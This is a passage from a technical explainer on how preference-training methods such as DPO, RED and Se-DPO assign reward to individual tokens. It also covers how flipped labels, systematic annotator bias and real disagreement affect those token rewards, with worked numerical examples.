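V is the *value* of a prefix, which is roughly the expected reward from that point on under the best policy. It acts as a potential, so DPO's token rewards are a shaped version of whatever reward r underlies the labels. The right-hand side is called the *optimal advantage*, and it measures how much a token raises or lowers the expected reward. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model is already likely to write "Canberra", so that word raises the expected reward only slightly, while "Sydney" would lower it a lot.

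Reading the rewards this way assumes that training has reached the optimum. Zhao and colleagues concede that the split isn't unique, but defend it as a practical convention because a given model and reference always produce the same numbers. This makes the numbers reproducible but doesn't show that they accurately record what annotators cared about. Zhao and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that DPO can attach high importance to punctuation and line breaks, which they attribute to measuring too early in training. Like DPO's rewards, the importance weights that their own method learns shift during training. Only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth early on were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

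Even the sign of a DPO reward is hard to interpret, because a negative reward on a token in a preferred response doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw. The average reward over the tokens that the reference model would write equals −β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from the reference, so it is negative for any model that has changed at all. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before DPO, and the rewards of those responses then tend to fall during DPO. When Rafailov and colleagues did this with the Reddit summaries, average rewards fell for both preferred and rejected summaries, while the margin between them grew.

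### Dividing up a finished score

Methods that keep a separate reward model can start from its score for the finished response and give each token a share. In Attention Based Credit (ABC), Chan and colleagues take the shares from the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much information the model draws from each token when it computes the score. They average the weights in the last layer, rescale them to add up to 1, and multiply:

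reward of token t = αₜ × R,

where αₜ is the token's share and R is the score of the whole response.

ABC assumes that the attention a token receives measures its contribution to the reward model's score. But a model may attend to a word mainly to interpret other words. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that ABC did worse on question answering than ordinary training with a single reward at the end. The paper suggests that attention weights don't capture what drives the reward model's score, although it didn't test that explanation separately.

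This failure occurred despite a proof that ABC preserves the optimal policy. The potential in Chan and colleagues' proof includes the score of the finished response, which a prefix doesn't determine when the model samples its next tokens at random. The conclusion still holds because the shares add up to 1, which preserves the ranking of complete responses by total reward. Li and colleagues' result shows that this may be little help to a model that never reaches the optimum.

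Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, call it "ill-posed" to derive token rewards directly from one score. They divide the score among sentences first and then among the tokens of each sentence:

reward of token t in sentence i = R × (uᵢ / Σⱼ uⱼ) × cₜ.

The method estimates a sentence's influence uᵢ by replacing the sentence with several alternatives and recording how the reward model's score changes. A bargaining formula from game theory then balances the sentences' shares so that no single sentence dominates. A small neural network, trained during reinforcement learning without token labels, sets cₜ, the token's share within its sentence.

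Chen and colleagues present this balance as fairness between sentences. Annotators are probably not fair in this sense. If an annotator rejects a medical answer because one sentence recommends a dangerous dose, the harmless sentences around it have little to do with the choice, but the formula is designed to keep their shares from shrinking too far.

Neither ABC nor S2T-RLHF allows negative shares, so every token in a response gets a reward with the same sign, even a wrong date in a good answer or a correct date in a bad one. In ABC, the sign is also partly arbitrary. Adding a constant to every reward model score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but it can make a negative R positive and flip the sign of every token reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually subtract a baseline, which would remove much of this shift during training, but the raw token rewards would still mislead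 an auditor. Chen and colleagues avoid the arbitrary zero in practice by applying their shares to the response's advantage over a baseline.

### Scoring the response as it grows

Li and colleagues' own method, RED, runs the reward model on every prefix and gives each token the change in score:

reward of token t = R(prompt and tokens up to t) − R(prompt and tokens up to t − 1).

RED rewards each token by the change in score when it is added, so the rewards add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone. In one example, a user asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the answer begins with "Yes". That word gets the largest reward because the score rises most when it appears. Unlike ABC, RED can give both positive and negative rewards within one response, and adding a constant to all scores does not change the rewards.

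RED assumes that the reward model can judge unfinished text, but training on whole-response labels doesn't require it to. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a sentence's reward as the change in score from the start of the sentence to its end. If every sentence counts equally, the intermediate scores cancel from the response's total, leaving only the scores of the full response and the prompt. The training loss therefore doesn't constrain the intermediate scores. They probably still carry some information, since a model that can assess complete responses should be able to assess incomplete ones to some extent. But RED could extract quite different token rewards from two reward models that give every complete response the same score.

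Qiu and colleagues keep the intermediate scores in the loss by giving the sentences unequal, learned weights. A sentence gets more weight when the text up to that point is close in meaning to the whole response, which is another assumption about what matters to annotators. Their model beat an ordinary reward model by 2.7% on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks the better of two complete responses. It doesn't test whether the scores of individual sentences are right.

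### Segments and averages

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, train a reward model to score short stretches of text directly. They argue that tokens are too small to judge, since a tokenizer can produce fragments such as "cod" or "redd" whose contribution depends on what follows. Their method starts a new segment wherever a language model is unsure of the next token, on the theory that words within a phrase are easier to predict than the start of a new one. The score of a response is the average over its T segments:

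score of response = (1/T) × Σₜ r(segment t).

Yin and colleagues chose to average a response's segment scores after looking through the data. In one example, an annotator preferred an answer about long-lived trees that named the bristlecone pine over one that discussed climate and soil in general. The researchers take this as evidence that preferred responses are better on average. But if that one key phrase decided the preference, the example could equally support scoring a response by its best segment. They acknowledge that other datasets may need a different rule.

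Yin and colleagues train the reward model on the average of the segment rewards, but then use reinforcement learning to maximize their sum, dividing each segment's reward evenly among its tokens. Adding the same constant to every segment's reward doesn't change the difference between two responses' averages, so the preference labels can't determine the constant. The constant does change the sum, however, so a positive one favors responses with more segments and a negative one favors responses with fewer.

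*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example of what such a constant can do. A simulated agent loses one point for every step it takes towards a goal, so it learns to get there quickly. If the −1 becomes +1, the agent learns to avoid the goal and wander forever. Yin and colleagues protect against this by subtracting the average reward at each relative position in a response. They introduce this step to scale rewards for training, but it also removes the undetermined constant, so the method depends on it.

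### One comparison at every position

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, make the strongest assumption of all, which is that the winning response is probably ahead at every position. If A won, then for each position t,

P(aₜ preferred to bₜ) = σ( S(prefix of A, aₜ) − S(prefix of B, bₜ) ).

S scores a token in its context. In one version of the method, the score is the expected total reward if the reference model finishes the response from that token.

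Both responses in the Canberra pair have seven tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. The fourth comparison is between "Australia" and "Sydney", and the sixth is between "Canberra" and "mate". These comparisons make no sense as judgments on words, but they are more reasonable as forecasts, since a response that begins "The capital of Australia" probably has better prospects than one that begins "Oh, that's Sydney".

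The two tokens at each position follow different prefixes, so Nguyen and colleagues add a correction. If A was already in a better position before its next token, a weight below 1 reduces how much of the preference is attributed to that token. Calculating the exact weight takes too much computation, so a small network estimates it. The correction depends only on the prefixes and can't fix cases where the winner wasn't ahead at that point. For example, an answer that opens with a rambling paragraph and then solves the user's problem may well win, and the method then treats the rambling as preferable to the other response's crisp opening.

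### Three sets of scores for "Oh, that's Sydney, mate!"

The numbers below are invented but follow the formulas of ABC, RED, and the segment method of Yin and colleagues. In each case, the reward model gives the whole response a score of −0.5.

For ABC, suppose 20% of the attention goes to "Oh, that's", 30% to "Sydney," and 50% to "mate!". For RED, suppose the score is 0.1 for the prompt alone, 0.2 after "Oh, that's", −0.6 after "Sydney," and −0.5 at the end. For the segment method, suppose the reward model gives "Oh, that's" −0.2 and "Sydney, mate!" −0.8, for an average of −0.5.

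| Piece of text | ABC | RED | Segment rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh, that's" | −0.10 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| "Sydney," | −0.15 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| "mate!" | −0.25 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.6 | −1.0 |

An auditor using ABC would conclude that the main problem was "mate!". RED puts the whole penalty on the wrong city and gives "mate!" a small reward. The segment method can't separate the two because they fall in the same segment. The sums differ because RED subtracts the prompt's score, while the segment method adds up rewards that the reward model had averaged (before the adjustment for position).

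RED's token rewards look the most sensible here, but only because the invented prefix scores came from a reward model that penalizes naming the wrong capital of Australia. If the reward model had learned to penalize "mate" instead, RED would have put the penalty there. Adding 1 to every reward model score would leave the predicted preferences and RED's rewards unchanged, but it would change ABC's reward for "Sydney," from −0.15 to +0.15.

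### Is the quality of a response a sum of its parts?

Mathematically, a response's score can always be written as a sum of token scores, provided that each token's score may depend on everything before it. If an answer names Canberra twice, the first mention can score 0.5 and the second 0. Rafailov and colleagues' proof that DPO can represent any pattern of preferences in the Bradley-Terry family relies on this dependence on earlier tokens. Because such a sum always exists, no experiment on whole responses could refute additivity.

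Writing a response's score as a sum of token scores becomes a real assumption when someone treats each token's score as that token's own contribution. The false answers "The capital isn't Canberra" and "Canberra isn't the capital" make the same mistake, which comes from the combination of words and not from any single word. A prefix-based method would probably put most of the penalty on "Canberra" in the first answer and on the words after "isn't" in the second, because that is where each sentence becomes false. Word order therefore determines which token is penalized. A sum of separate contributions is an even worse description of tasks in which one wrong step ruins the whole solution.

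Prefix-based scores also judge a token by what it suggests about the rest of the response, while annotators judge the finished text. Suppose the answer to a question about Australia's capital is "Sydney is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra." After the first word, the response looks likely to be wrong, so RED would probably penalize "Sydney" and then give the points back as the sentence recovers. The scores add up to the right total, but the penalty falls on a word that a reader of the full sentence has no reason to dislike. ABC avoids this problem by computing its shares from the finished text.

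Annotators also may not weigh every part of a response. Someone who stops reading at "Sydney" never considers "mate!", so their label contains no information about that word, but DPO, ABC, RED and the segment method all assign it a score. S2T-RLHF even discourages concentrating credit on one sentence when an annotator based their choice on that sentence alone.

### How people combine the parts

Knox and colleagues (2022) directly tested how people judge a sequence of actions. Online participants compared short clips of a delivery van moving across a 10-by-10 grid. The van lost points for each move, gained 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants first learned these rules, with the points expressed in dollars. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

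One theory was that people add up the rewards within each clip. The other was that they judge by *regret*, or how far the van's moves fell short of the best available ones. These theories can predict different preferences. For example, the van might lose 2 points in each of two clips, but move towards its destination in the first and away from it in the second. People would rate the clips equally if they added up rewards, but would prefer the first if they judged by regret.

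Regret predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave about 57% probability to the choice a person made, and the summed-reward model about 54%. The difference is modest, and neither model predicted individual choices well. In a separate analysis of pairs of clips with the same difference in summed rewards, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position had improved more, so they evidently considered where the van was heading as well as what had happened so far.

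Knox and colleagues point out that regret and summed reward predict the same choices when two sequences start in the same place, both run to the end, and no action has a random outcome. Two complete responses to one prompt, the usual preference pair, meet these conditions because each chosen token is simply added to the text. The difference between the two theories therefore doesn't show that the usual model of chatbot preferences is wrong for these pairs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also notes that the standard way of fine-tuning language models can be derived from either theory.

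The choice of theory still affects what a token's score means. Under the summed-reward theory, the score represents something the annotator valued at that point. Under regret, it measures how good a decision the token was, given what could have followed. We can't distinguish between these meanings using labels on complete responses. A delivery-van task with published prices is also very different from an answer about grief or tax law, where annotators may not know what the best continuation would have been.

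Both theories give each part equal weight in the sum, which may also be wrong. Psychologists have proposed a *peak-end rule*, which says that people's memory of an experience, such as a painful medical procedure, depends mostly on its most intense moment and its final one, and much less on its duration. If people judge answers the same way, adding a mediocre but correct closing paragraph could lower an answer's rating even though the paragraph is useful. But readers can look back at a text, unlike patients recalling a procedure, so the rule may not apply.

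Some reward models allow for more complicated judgments. Qiu and colleagues mention Preference Transformer (Kim and colleagues, 2023), in which the reward for a step can depend on earlier steps. Token rewards in language models usually have this flexibility already, since they depend on the whole prefix. This flexibility lets a model represent more kinds of judgment, but it doesn't show which kind people use.

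### Does a training signal have to be faithful?

A developer could reasonably reply that none of this matters if the trained model is good. Token rewards could speed up training even if they don't reflect why anyone preferred the response. Chen and colleagues say they put stable training ahead of precise allocation, and Li and colleagues, citing earlier theory, argue that a redistribution of rewards can help even if it isn't optimal.

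Good evidence supports the reply. In question answering, RED did better than ordinary training with all three language models that Li and colleagues tried. When GPT-4o-mini compared answers from models trained with S2T-RLHF and ABC, it chose the S2T-RLHF answer in 51.5% of cases and the ABC answer in 38.0%. Neither RED nor S2T-RLHF used labels on tokens or sentences.

Knox and colleagues' 2023 paper gives a theoretical reason why a wrong account of human judgment can be harmless. If people judge by regret but the algorithm models them as adding up rewards, it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. This mistake leaves the optimal behavior unchanged if the best action in every situation has an advantage of exactly zero. Learned advantages don't satisfy that condition perfectly, but treating them as rewards changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 runs on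 small grid worlds.

Those results don't transfer directly to tokens, because Knox and colleagues treat a chatbot's complete response as a single action. They also warn against trusting the usual model blindly, since errors in the learned advantage can give an agent an arbitrary tendency to end a task early or keep going. A language model can stop at any token, so a similar error could make its answers too short or too long.

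The guarantee from shaping covers only the optimum of the reward model's *total* score, including any mistakes in that score. If the reward model penalizes the word "mate", every way of dividing its score, faithful or not, preserves that penalty. The guarantee doesn't cover methods that change the totals, such as Qiu and colleagues' weighted sentences or Yin and colleagues' move from averages to sums. It doesn't cover Zhao and colleagues' token weights either. In ordinary DPO, the unknown constant Z cancels between the two responses. With a different weight on each token, the corresponding terms generally don't cancel, so Zhao and colleagues describe their objective as an approximation.

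So the reply works for a developer who wants a better chatbot and checks the result on complete answers, but not for someone who uses token scores to find biased passages, decide which sentences to delete, or explain to a user why an answer scored badly. Those uses require scores that are accurate for each part of an answer, and better performance on whole answers is weak evidence of that accuracy.

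Changing one part of a response and asking people to choose again would give more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues similarly replace single sentences, but they record the change in the reward model's score rather than in people's choices. If annotators compared the same edited responses, the results would show how much each sentence mattered to them in that context. This would be too expensive for every sentence in a large dataset, but a few hundred edits would be enough to check whether a method's scores match people's choices better than an even split does.

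## When a preference label is wrong, which tokens carry the error?

In DPO, every token in both responses carries the error, starting from the first word on which the responses differ. The update contains no information about which words the annotator misread, so a wrong label reverses the direction of training for all these tokens, including punctuation. Whether this does lasting damage depends on how many correctly labelled pairs involve the same tokens, and on whether the wrong labels tend to be wrong in the same direction.

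### One flipped pair

Write m for the margin, which here always means the score of the truly better response minus the score of the other. When the label is correct, the DPO loss is −log σ(m), and its slope with respect to m is −σ(−m). The margin rises by β for each unit added to the log-probability of a token in the better response, and falls by β for each unit added in the other. So a training step pushes the log-probability of every token in the better response up with strength

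β σ(−m)

and that of every token in the other response down with the same strength. At the start of training, when m is 0, this is the familiar β/2. It fades to 0.27β at a margin of 1 and 0.05β at a margin of 3.

Suppose an annotator means to pick the Canberra answer but hits the wrong button. The push then has strength βσ(m) and goes the other way, making "The" and "Canberra" less likely and "Sydney" and "mate!" more likely.

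Because σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, the correct push and the wrong one differ by β at every margin. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, state this as a lemma for log-linear models, which score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. In these models, a flip shifts the update by β times the difference between the two responses' features at any point in training. A flip between two nearly identical summaries therefore does little harm, and the harm grows as the responses become more different.

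If two responses begin with the same words, those words contribute nothing to the update, whether or not the label is right. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the first five words have the same probabilities in both responses, so the upward and downward pushes on them cancel exactly. After the first difference, the pushes cancel only partially. A full stop after "Canberra" follows a different prefix from one after "Sydney", although a network probably treats the two much alike.

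Training also doesn't change all tokens equally, even when it pushes equally on their log-probabilities. A language model computes its next-token probabilities from raw scores called logits, and the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus the token's probability. If the model gives "is" a probability of 98% and "Canberra" 60%, the slopes are 0.02 and 0.4, so the push on the logit of "Canberra" is 20 times as strong. A wrong label therefore mainly affects tokens the model was unsure about. Some of these state facts, but others are arbitrary choices of style, such as opening with "Oh" rather than "Well".

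Methods with a separate reward model pass the error on differently. Suppose a few flipped labels leave the reward model's score for "Oh, that's Sydney, mate!" one point too high. With the attention shares from the earlier example, ABC would add 0.5 to the reward for "mate!" and 0.3 to the reward for "Sydney,". RED would add the point where the error first appears in the prefix scores. If the reward model overrates every prefix that contains "Sydney", RED adds the whole point to that word. If it overrates every prefix equally, including the bare prompt, the error cancels out of RED's rewards.

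### When 30% of labels are wrong

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of preference labels are incorrect or ambiguous. These estimates combine labeling mistakes with real disagreement, but 30% is a reasonable value for a worked example.

If annotators reverse each label with probability ε, the average push on a token in the better response is

(1 − ε) · βσ(−m) − ε · βσ(m) = β(σ(−m) − ε).

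| Margin | Push with no flips | Average push with 30% flips | Strength of one flipped pair relative to one correct pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50β | 0.20β | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.30β | 0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.05β | −0.25β | 20 |

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) show in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* that if a share q of the labels favors a response, the margin that minimizes the DPO loss is ln(q/(1 − q)). When 70% of the labels favor a response, that margin is 0.85. The average update starts at 40% of its usual strength, falls to zero at that margin, and reduces the margin if it goes any higher.

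People are seldom unanimous even when nobody slips, so q depends on both the real preference and the flip rate. Liang and colleagues show that flips pull any preference towards 50%:

observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2ε) × (true preference − ½).

If 30% of labels are flipped, a 90% preference looks like 66%, and a 60% preference looks like 54%. The margins shrink from 2.20 to 0.66 and from 0.41 to 0.16. The better response stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, so with unlimited data the model would still learn which response people prefer, but with less confidence.

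This damage is fairly mild. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that the same expression, σ(−m) − ε, appears in a version of DPO that deliberately softens its labels to prevent overconfidence. On average, then, random flips act like a precaution that some developers already take. But a model trains on individual pairs, and the average doesn't describe the effect of any one flipped pair.

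### Late in training

At a margin of 3, a flipped pair pushes about 20 times as hard as a correct one. The ratio is e^m, where m is the margin, so it grows quickly as the model improves. If 30% of pairs had flipped labels and the model had reached a margin of 3 on every pair, the flipped pairs would supply about 90% of the total push. Wrong labels can dominate late training because correctly labeled pairs push very little by then.

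The average push stops at a margin of 0.85 for pairs whose margins move together. A large model can also fit pairs individually, so the margin on correctly labelled pairs can reach 3 while the model memorizes the wrong answers to the others. The push from a flipped pair fades as the model memorizes it. The model can presumably do this most easily through tokens peculiar to that pair, such as a name or an odd turn of phrase, because few other pairs push those tokens back.

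Liang and colleagues got results that fit this account. They trained models with DPO on the Reddit summaries after flipping 20% of the labels at random, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones that annotators had preferred. Mistral-7B won 56.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data but 48.6% after three. Llama-2-7B fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. Without the added flips, Llama-2-7B improved from 49.0% to 53.6% between the first pass and the second. They didn't examine individual tokens, so the results don't show whether the damage was concentrated on rare ones.

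The same experiments suggest that few flipped pairs stand out as sharply as the 20-fold ratio implies. Only about 34% of the pairs in the fifth with the largest DPO losses had flipped labels. If most flipped pairs stood out that sharply, they would have very large losses, and a developer could find them by sorting. The losses of clean and flipped pairs also looked more alike after the second pass than after the first, which is consistent with memorization, though Liang and colleagues measured the second set of losses against a different reference model.

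Evidence conflicts on whether models learn wrong labels before or after correct ones. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models trained on sums, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, a model gave the correct answer to nearly all of the mislabelled sums, although its training data contained only wrong answers to them. It memorized the wrong answers later. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that wrong labels were learned slightly before correct ones when every update used the whole dataset. DPO normally uses small batches, so this result may not apply to it. Neither study involved preferences. A model can work out the single right answer to a sum from the other examples, but it has much less chance of working out which of two wedding summaries an annotator meant to choose.

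### Common tokens and rare tokens

A simple linear model illustrates what happens to errors across a dataset, though it leaves out most of the complexity of language models. Suppose each token has a fixed weight, and annotators score each response as the sum of its tokens' weights plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If we estimate the weights from these scores and tokens occur independently of each other, the standard error of a token's estimated weight is about 1/√n, where n is the number of responses that contain the token.

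Suppose also that the true weight of "mate" is zero, but annotators take off 0.1 points whenever they see it.

| Responses containing "mate" | Standard error from random errors | Average estimate of its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 400 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | −0.10 |

A token that appears in 25 responses has 20 times the standard error of one that appears in 10,000. Independent errors largely cancel for common tokens but remain large for rare ones, while the constant penalty doesn't cancel for either.

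More data even makes the penalty more statistically significant. With 25 responses, the estimate is half a standard error from zero, and a careful analyst would ignore it. With 10,000, it is ten standard errors from zero, and the analyst could not tell it from a real preference by looking at the scores. Keeping only the statistically significant token weights would remove many random errors but keep the bias.

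If two features always occur together, like the correct city and the formal tone in the Canberra pair, the scores determine only the sum of their weights, however often the features appear. If the correlation is 0.99 instead of perfect, the standard error of each weight is still about seven times larger than if the features were independent. The weight of a token that appears in 10,000 responses is then estimated about as poorly as that of an independent token that appears in 200.

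Tests on whole responses can miss these errors. If an estimate is too high for one feature and too low for the other by the same amount, the total is still right whenever both features are present.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a related result for language models. They study log-linear models trained with a form of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate. The error in the model's parameters is at most proportional to

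1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of preference pairs. At a flip rate of 30%, this bound is 2.5 times as large as with clean labels, so keeping the same guarantee takes 6.25 times as many pairs. The bound measures the error in a way that gives more weight to combinations of features that differ often between the two responses in a pair. It therefore promises little about combinations that seldom differ. If some combination never differs, the parameters need not approach their true values however many pairs annotators label.

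In a real language model, words share weights, so what the model learns about "buddy" and "pal" also affects how it treats "mate". This should reduce the error on rare words, but it also means that a wrong label on a pair containing "mate" can change how the model treats "buddy", even when neither response contains that word. The error probably depends on how often a feature such as informality appears, rather than how often the word does, so a common word used in a rare way could still have a large error.

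Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, provide some evidence that random errors get diluted. They prove that a model can keep a very low error rate when labels are flipped at random, given enough pairs and enough separation between the two kinds of example in the model's internal representations. The number of pairs needed again grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to recognize statements that express particular traits, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates for a trait with widely separated examples than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where the examples were closer together.

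In their theory, however, each response is a single token. A wrong label can affect only that token, so the result covers how errors cancel between pairs but not how one error spreads over a 500-token answer.

### Errors that lean the same way

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and systematic label errors. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on human comparisons of dialogue responses. In one version they flipped labels at random. In the other they flipped them based on response length, so that the data favored shorter answers. When they flipped at least 20% of the labels by length, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, predicted preferences worse than plain DPO did. A plausible reason is that such methods give less influence to pairs that contradict the general pattern, and a systematic error can become part of that pattern.

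A length bias can be hard to detect by inspecting single tokens. A penalty of 0.002 on every token lowers the score of a 500-token answer by one point, enough to cut its chance of being preferred from 50% to 27%. Yet an auditor who checked the tokens one by one would see nothing unusual. The same bias could instead fall entirely on the token that ends a response, as a bonus for stopping early.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found similar behavior with labels that nobody had deliberately corrupted. They trained a small reward model 25 times on different parts of two human preference datasets. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and left out of the other five, so they could compare the model's predictions with and without it.

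The reward models tended to get unseen pairs right when annotators had preferred the longer or more complex response, but usually needed to have trained on the pair when annotators had preferred the simpler one. They also readily predicted that people would prefer an answer that did as the user asked, but had to memorize cases in which people preferred a refusal. In the collection with responses from 21 different language models, the reward models also relied heavily on the style of the model that wrote each response.

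These are correlations, and people often have good reasons to prefer longer and more compliant answers, so the learned rule isn't simply an error. The exceptions are more worrying, because a minority of careful labels can have as little effect on new responses as random noise. An annotator might break the rule by mistake or by correctly preferring a one-word answer to a rambling one. Either way, the reward model can only memorize that pair, and it still scores longer answers higher on new pairs.

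Some errors fall between random and systematic. The flip rate may depend on the pair, as Qu and colleagues allow in their theory. Suppose annotators find technical answers hard to check and reverse 40% of those labels, but reverse only 10% of labels on friendly small talk. By Liang and colleagues' formula, a true 90% preference would appear in the labels as 58% for technical answers and 82% for small talk, which correspond to margins of 0.32 and 1.52. The model would learn to weight friendliness almost five times as heavily as technical correctness. Even though each slip was random and no annotator was biased, the errors would favor friendliness across the whole dataset, and collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

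### Token rewards over a training run

Se-DPO, the method of Zhao and colleagues, tries to account for differences in how reliable token-level rewards are. It multiplies each token's reward by a *credit*, which they update during training because the rewards fluctuate a great deal.

They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with DPO on 2,000 examples and recorded the token-level rewards at 15 points during training. Of the tokens whose rewards were in the top fifth by size early in training, 56% were still in the top fifth late in training. In the separate run that gave the 33.6% overlap for learned credits, the early and final credits had a correlation of 0.49.

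To decide how much credit each token should get, Zhao and colleagues treat a measured reward as a true reward rₜ plus noise with variance σₜ². If the noise is independent between tokens, the variance of the weighted total is the sum of cₜ²σₜ², where cₜ is the credit. They minimize this while holding the sum of cₜ|rₜ| fixed, so that the credits can't all shrink to zero. The solution is

cₜ ∝ |rₜ| / σₜ².

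If two tokens have equally large true rewards but one has four times the noise variance, that token gets a quarter of the credit.

The true rewards and variances are unknown, so the method substitutes quantities it can measure. It uses the size of the measured reward for |rₜ| and the reference model's *entropy* at that position for the variance. Entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many next tokens. To test entropy as a substitute, Zhao and colleagues computed how much each token's reward varied over the later half of training, and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two. The logit arithmetic above gives one reason to expect this, since a token's probability can hardly change when it is near 1. The correlation was weaker for tokens with large rewards, so a small neural network learns how to combine reward size and entropy.

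The table compares Se-DPO with ordinary DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger model. "Fixed credit" means the credits stayed frozen after a short initial period. Two reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM, supplied the preference labels.

| Labels | Benchmark | DPO | Fixed credit | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 41.7% | 42.3% | 47.2% |
| PairRM | Arena-Hard, win rate | 30.4% | 31.2% | 42.6% |
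| PairRM | MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| ArmoRM | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 40.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| ArmoRM | Arena-Hard, win rate | 36.2% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| ArmoRM | MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 6.9 |

Se-DPO did much better on the first two benchmarks, which compare answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. Updating the credits clearly mattered. With ArmoRM's labels, Se-DPO's AlpacaEval 2 answers were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but it kept most of its lead after a correction for length (47.4% against 38.2%).

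The lower MT-Bench scores are harder to reconcile with the idea that the method finds the tokens that matter. With PairRM's labels, Se-DPO scored 9.6 for writing but only 4.5 for reasoning, 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower average to those three subjects. Accurate token credit ought to help most in these subjects, because a single wrong token can ruin an answer. On a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, however, Se-DPO scored higher than DPO, 8.3 to 7.9.

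Zhao and colleagues measured the variance in these experiments across checkpoints of a single training run, with one set of labels, so it shows how much a token's reward moved during training, not how much label noise would change it. A reward can move a lot because the model is steadily learning something true. A reward that the model learned early from a wrong label and then kept would have a low variance, and the formula would treat it as reliable. It would also treat a constant penalty on "mate" as reliable, however large, because a constant adds nothing to the variance.

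To measure how annotators' errors affect token rewards, researchers would have to collect labels for the same pairs from several groups of people, train a model on each set, and compare the rewards for each token. They would also need to repeat the training with the same labels, since two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the annotators. Rewards that changed only when the labels did would point to noise or disagreement. The comparison would still miss any bias that all the groups shared.

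## What happens to real differences of opinion?

Ordinary preference training treats a sincere difference of opinion the same way as a mistake. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A, 40% prefer response B, and none of them makes a mistake. If each pair gets one label, about 60% of the labels on such pairs will favor A. The labels would look the same if everyone preferred A but accidentally reversed 40% of their choices. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same margin in both cases, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, so the labels provide no basis for giving the tokens different rewards.

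A developer would want to correct annotators' slips by getting cleaner labels, but might respond to a lasting difference of opinion by letting users pick the style they like.

### Telling opinions from slips

The problem isn't specific to Bradley-Terry. As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, comparisons encode only how often people choose one response over another. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what those frequencies leave open. They add a third possibility, which is that some annotators have no preference and guess because the form makes them choose. Here are three ways to get a 60% vote for A:

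| What produces the 60% | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A but reverses 40% of labels | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always prefer A and 40% always prefer B | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always prefer A and 80% guess | 48% | 40% |

Only the last column differs, and a dataset with one label per pair doesn't include it. Saravanan and colleagues prove that twice the gap between the two columns measures lasting disagreement, which is the variance between annotators in their average choice (counting A as +1 and B as −1). It is 0, 0.96 and 0.16 in the three rows. Repeat labels can't distinguish a crowd in which everyone guesses from one that often makes mistakes. A "no preference" button measures guessing directly, so a developer needs both the button and repeat labels.

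The average gap over a sample of pairs gives the average lasting disagreement in the dataset, so not every pair has to be repeated, but it doesn't show which pairs are responsible. The method also assumes that an annotator's second answer is independent of the first, so it will overestimate lasting disagreement if annotators remember their first choices and repeat them. Some lasting disagreement is error rather than a difference of opinion. An annotator who firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the same wrong label every time. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data.

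Annotators may often guess. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labels range from stable preferences, to weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, to answers with no preference behind them. On that view, it is premature to ask how to combine annotators' preferences before checking whether they have them.

### What annotators disagree about

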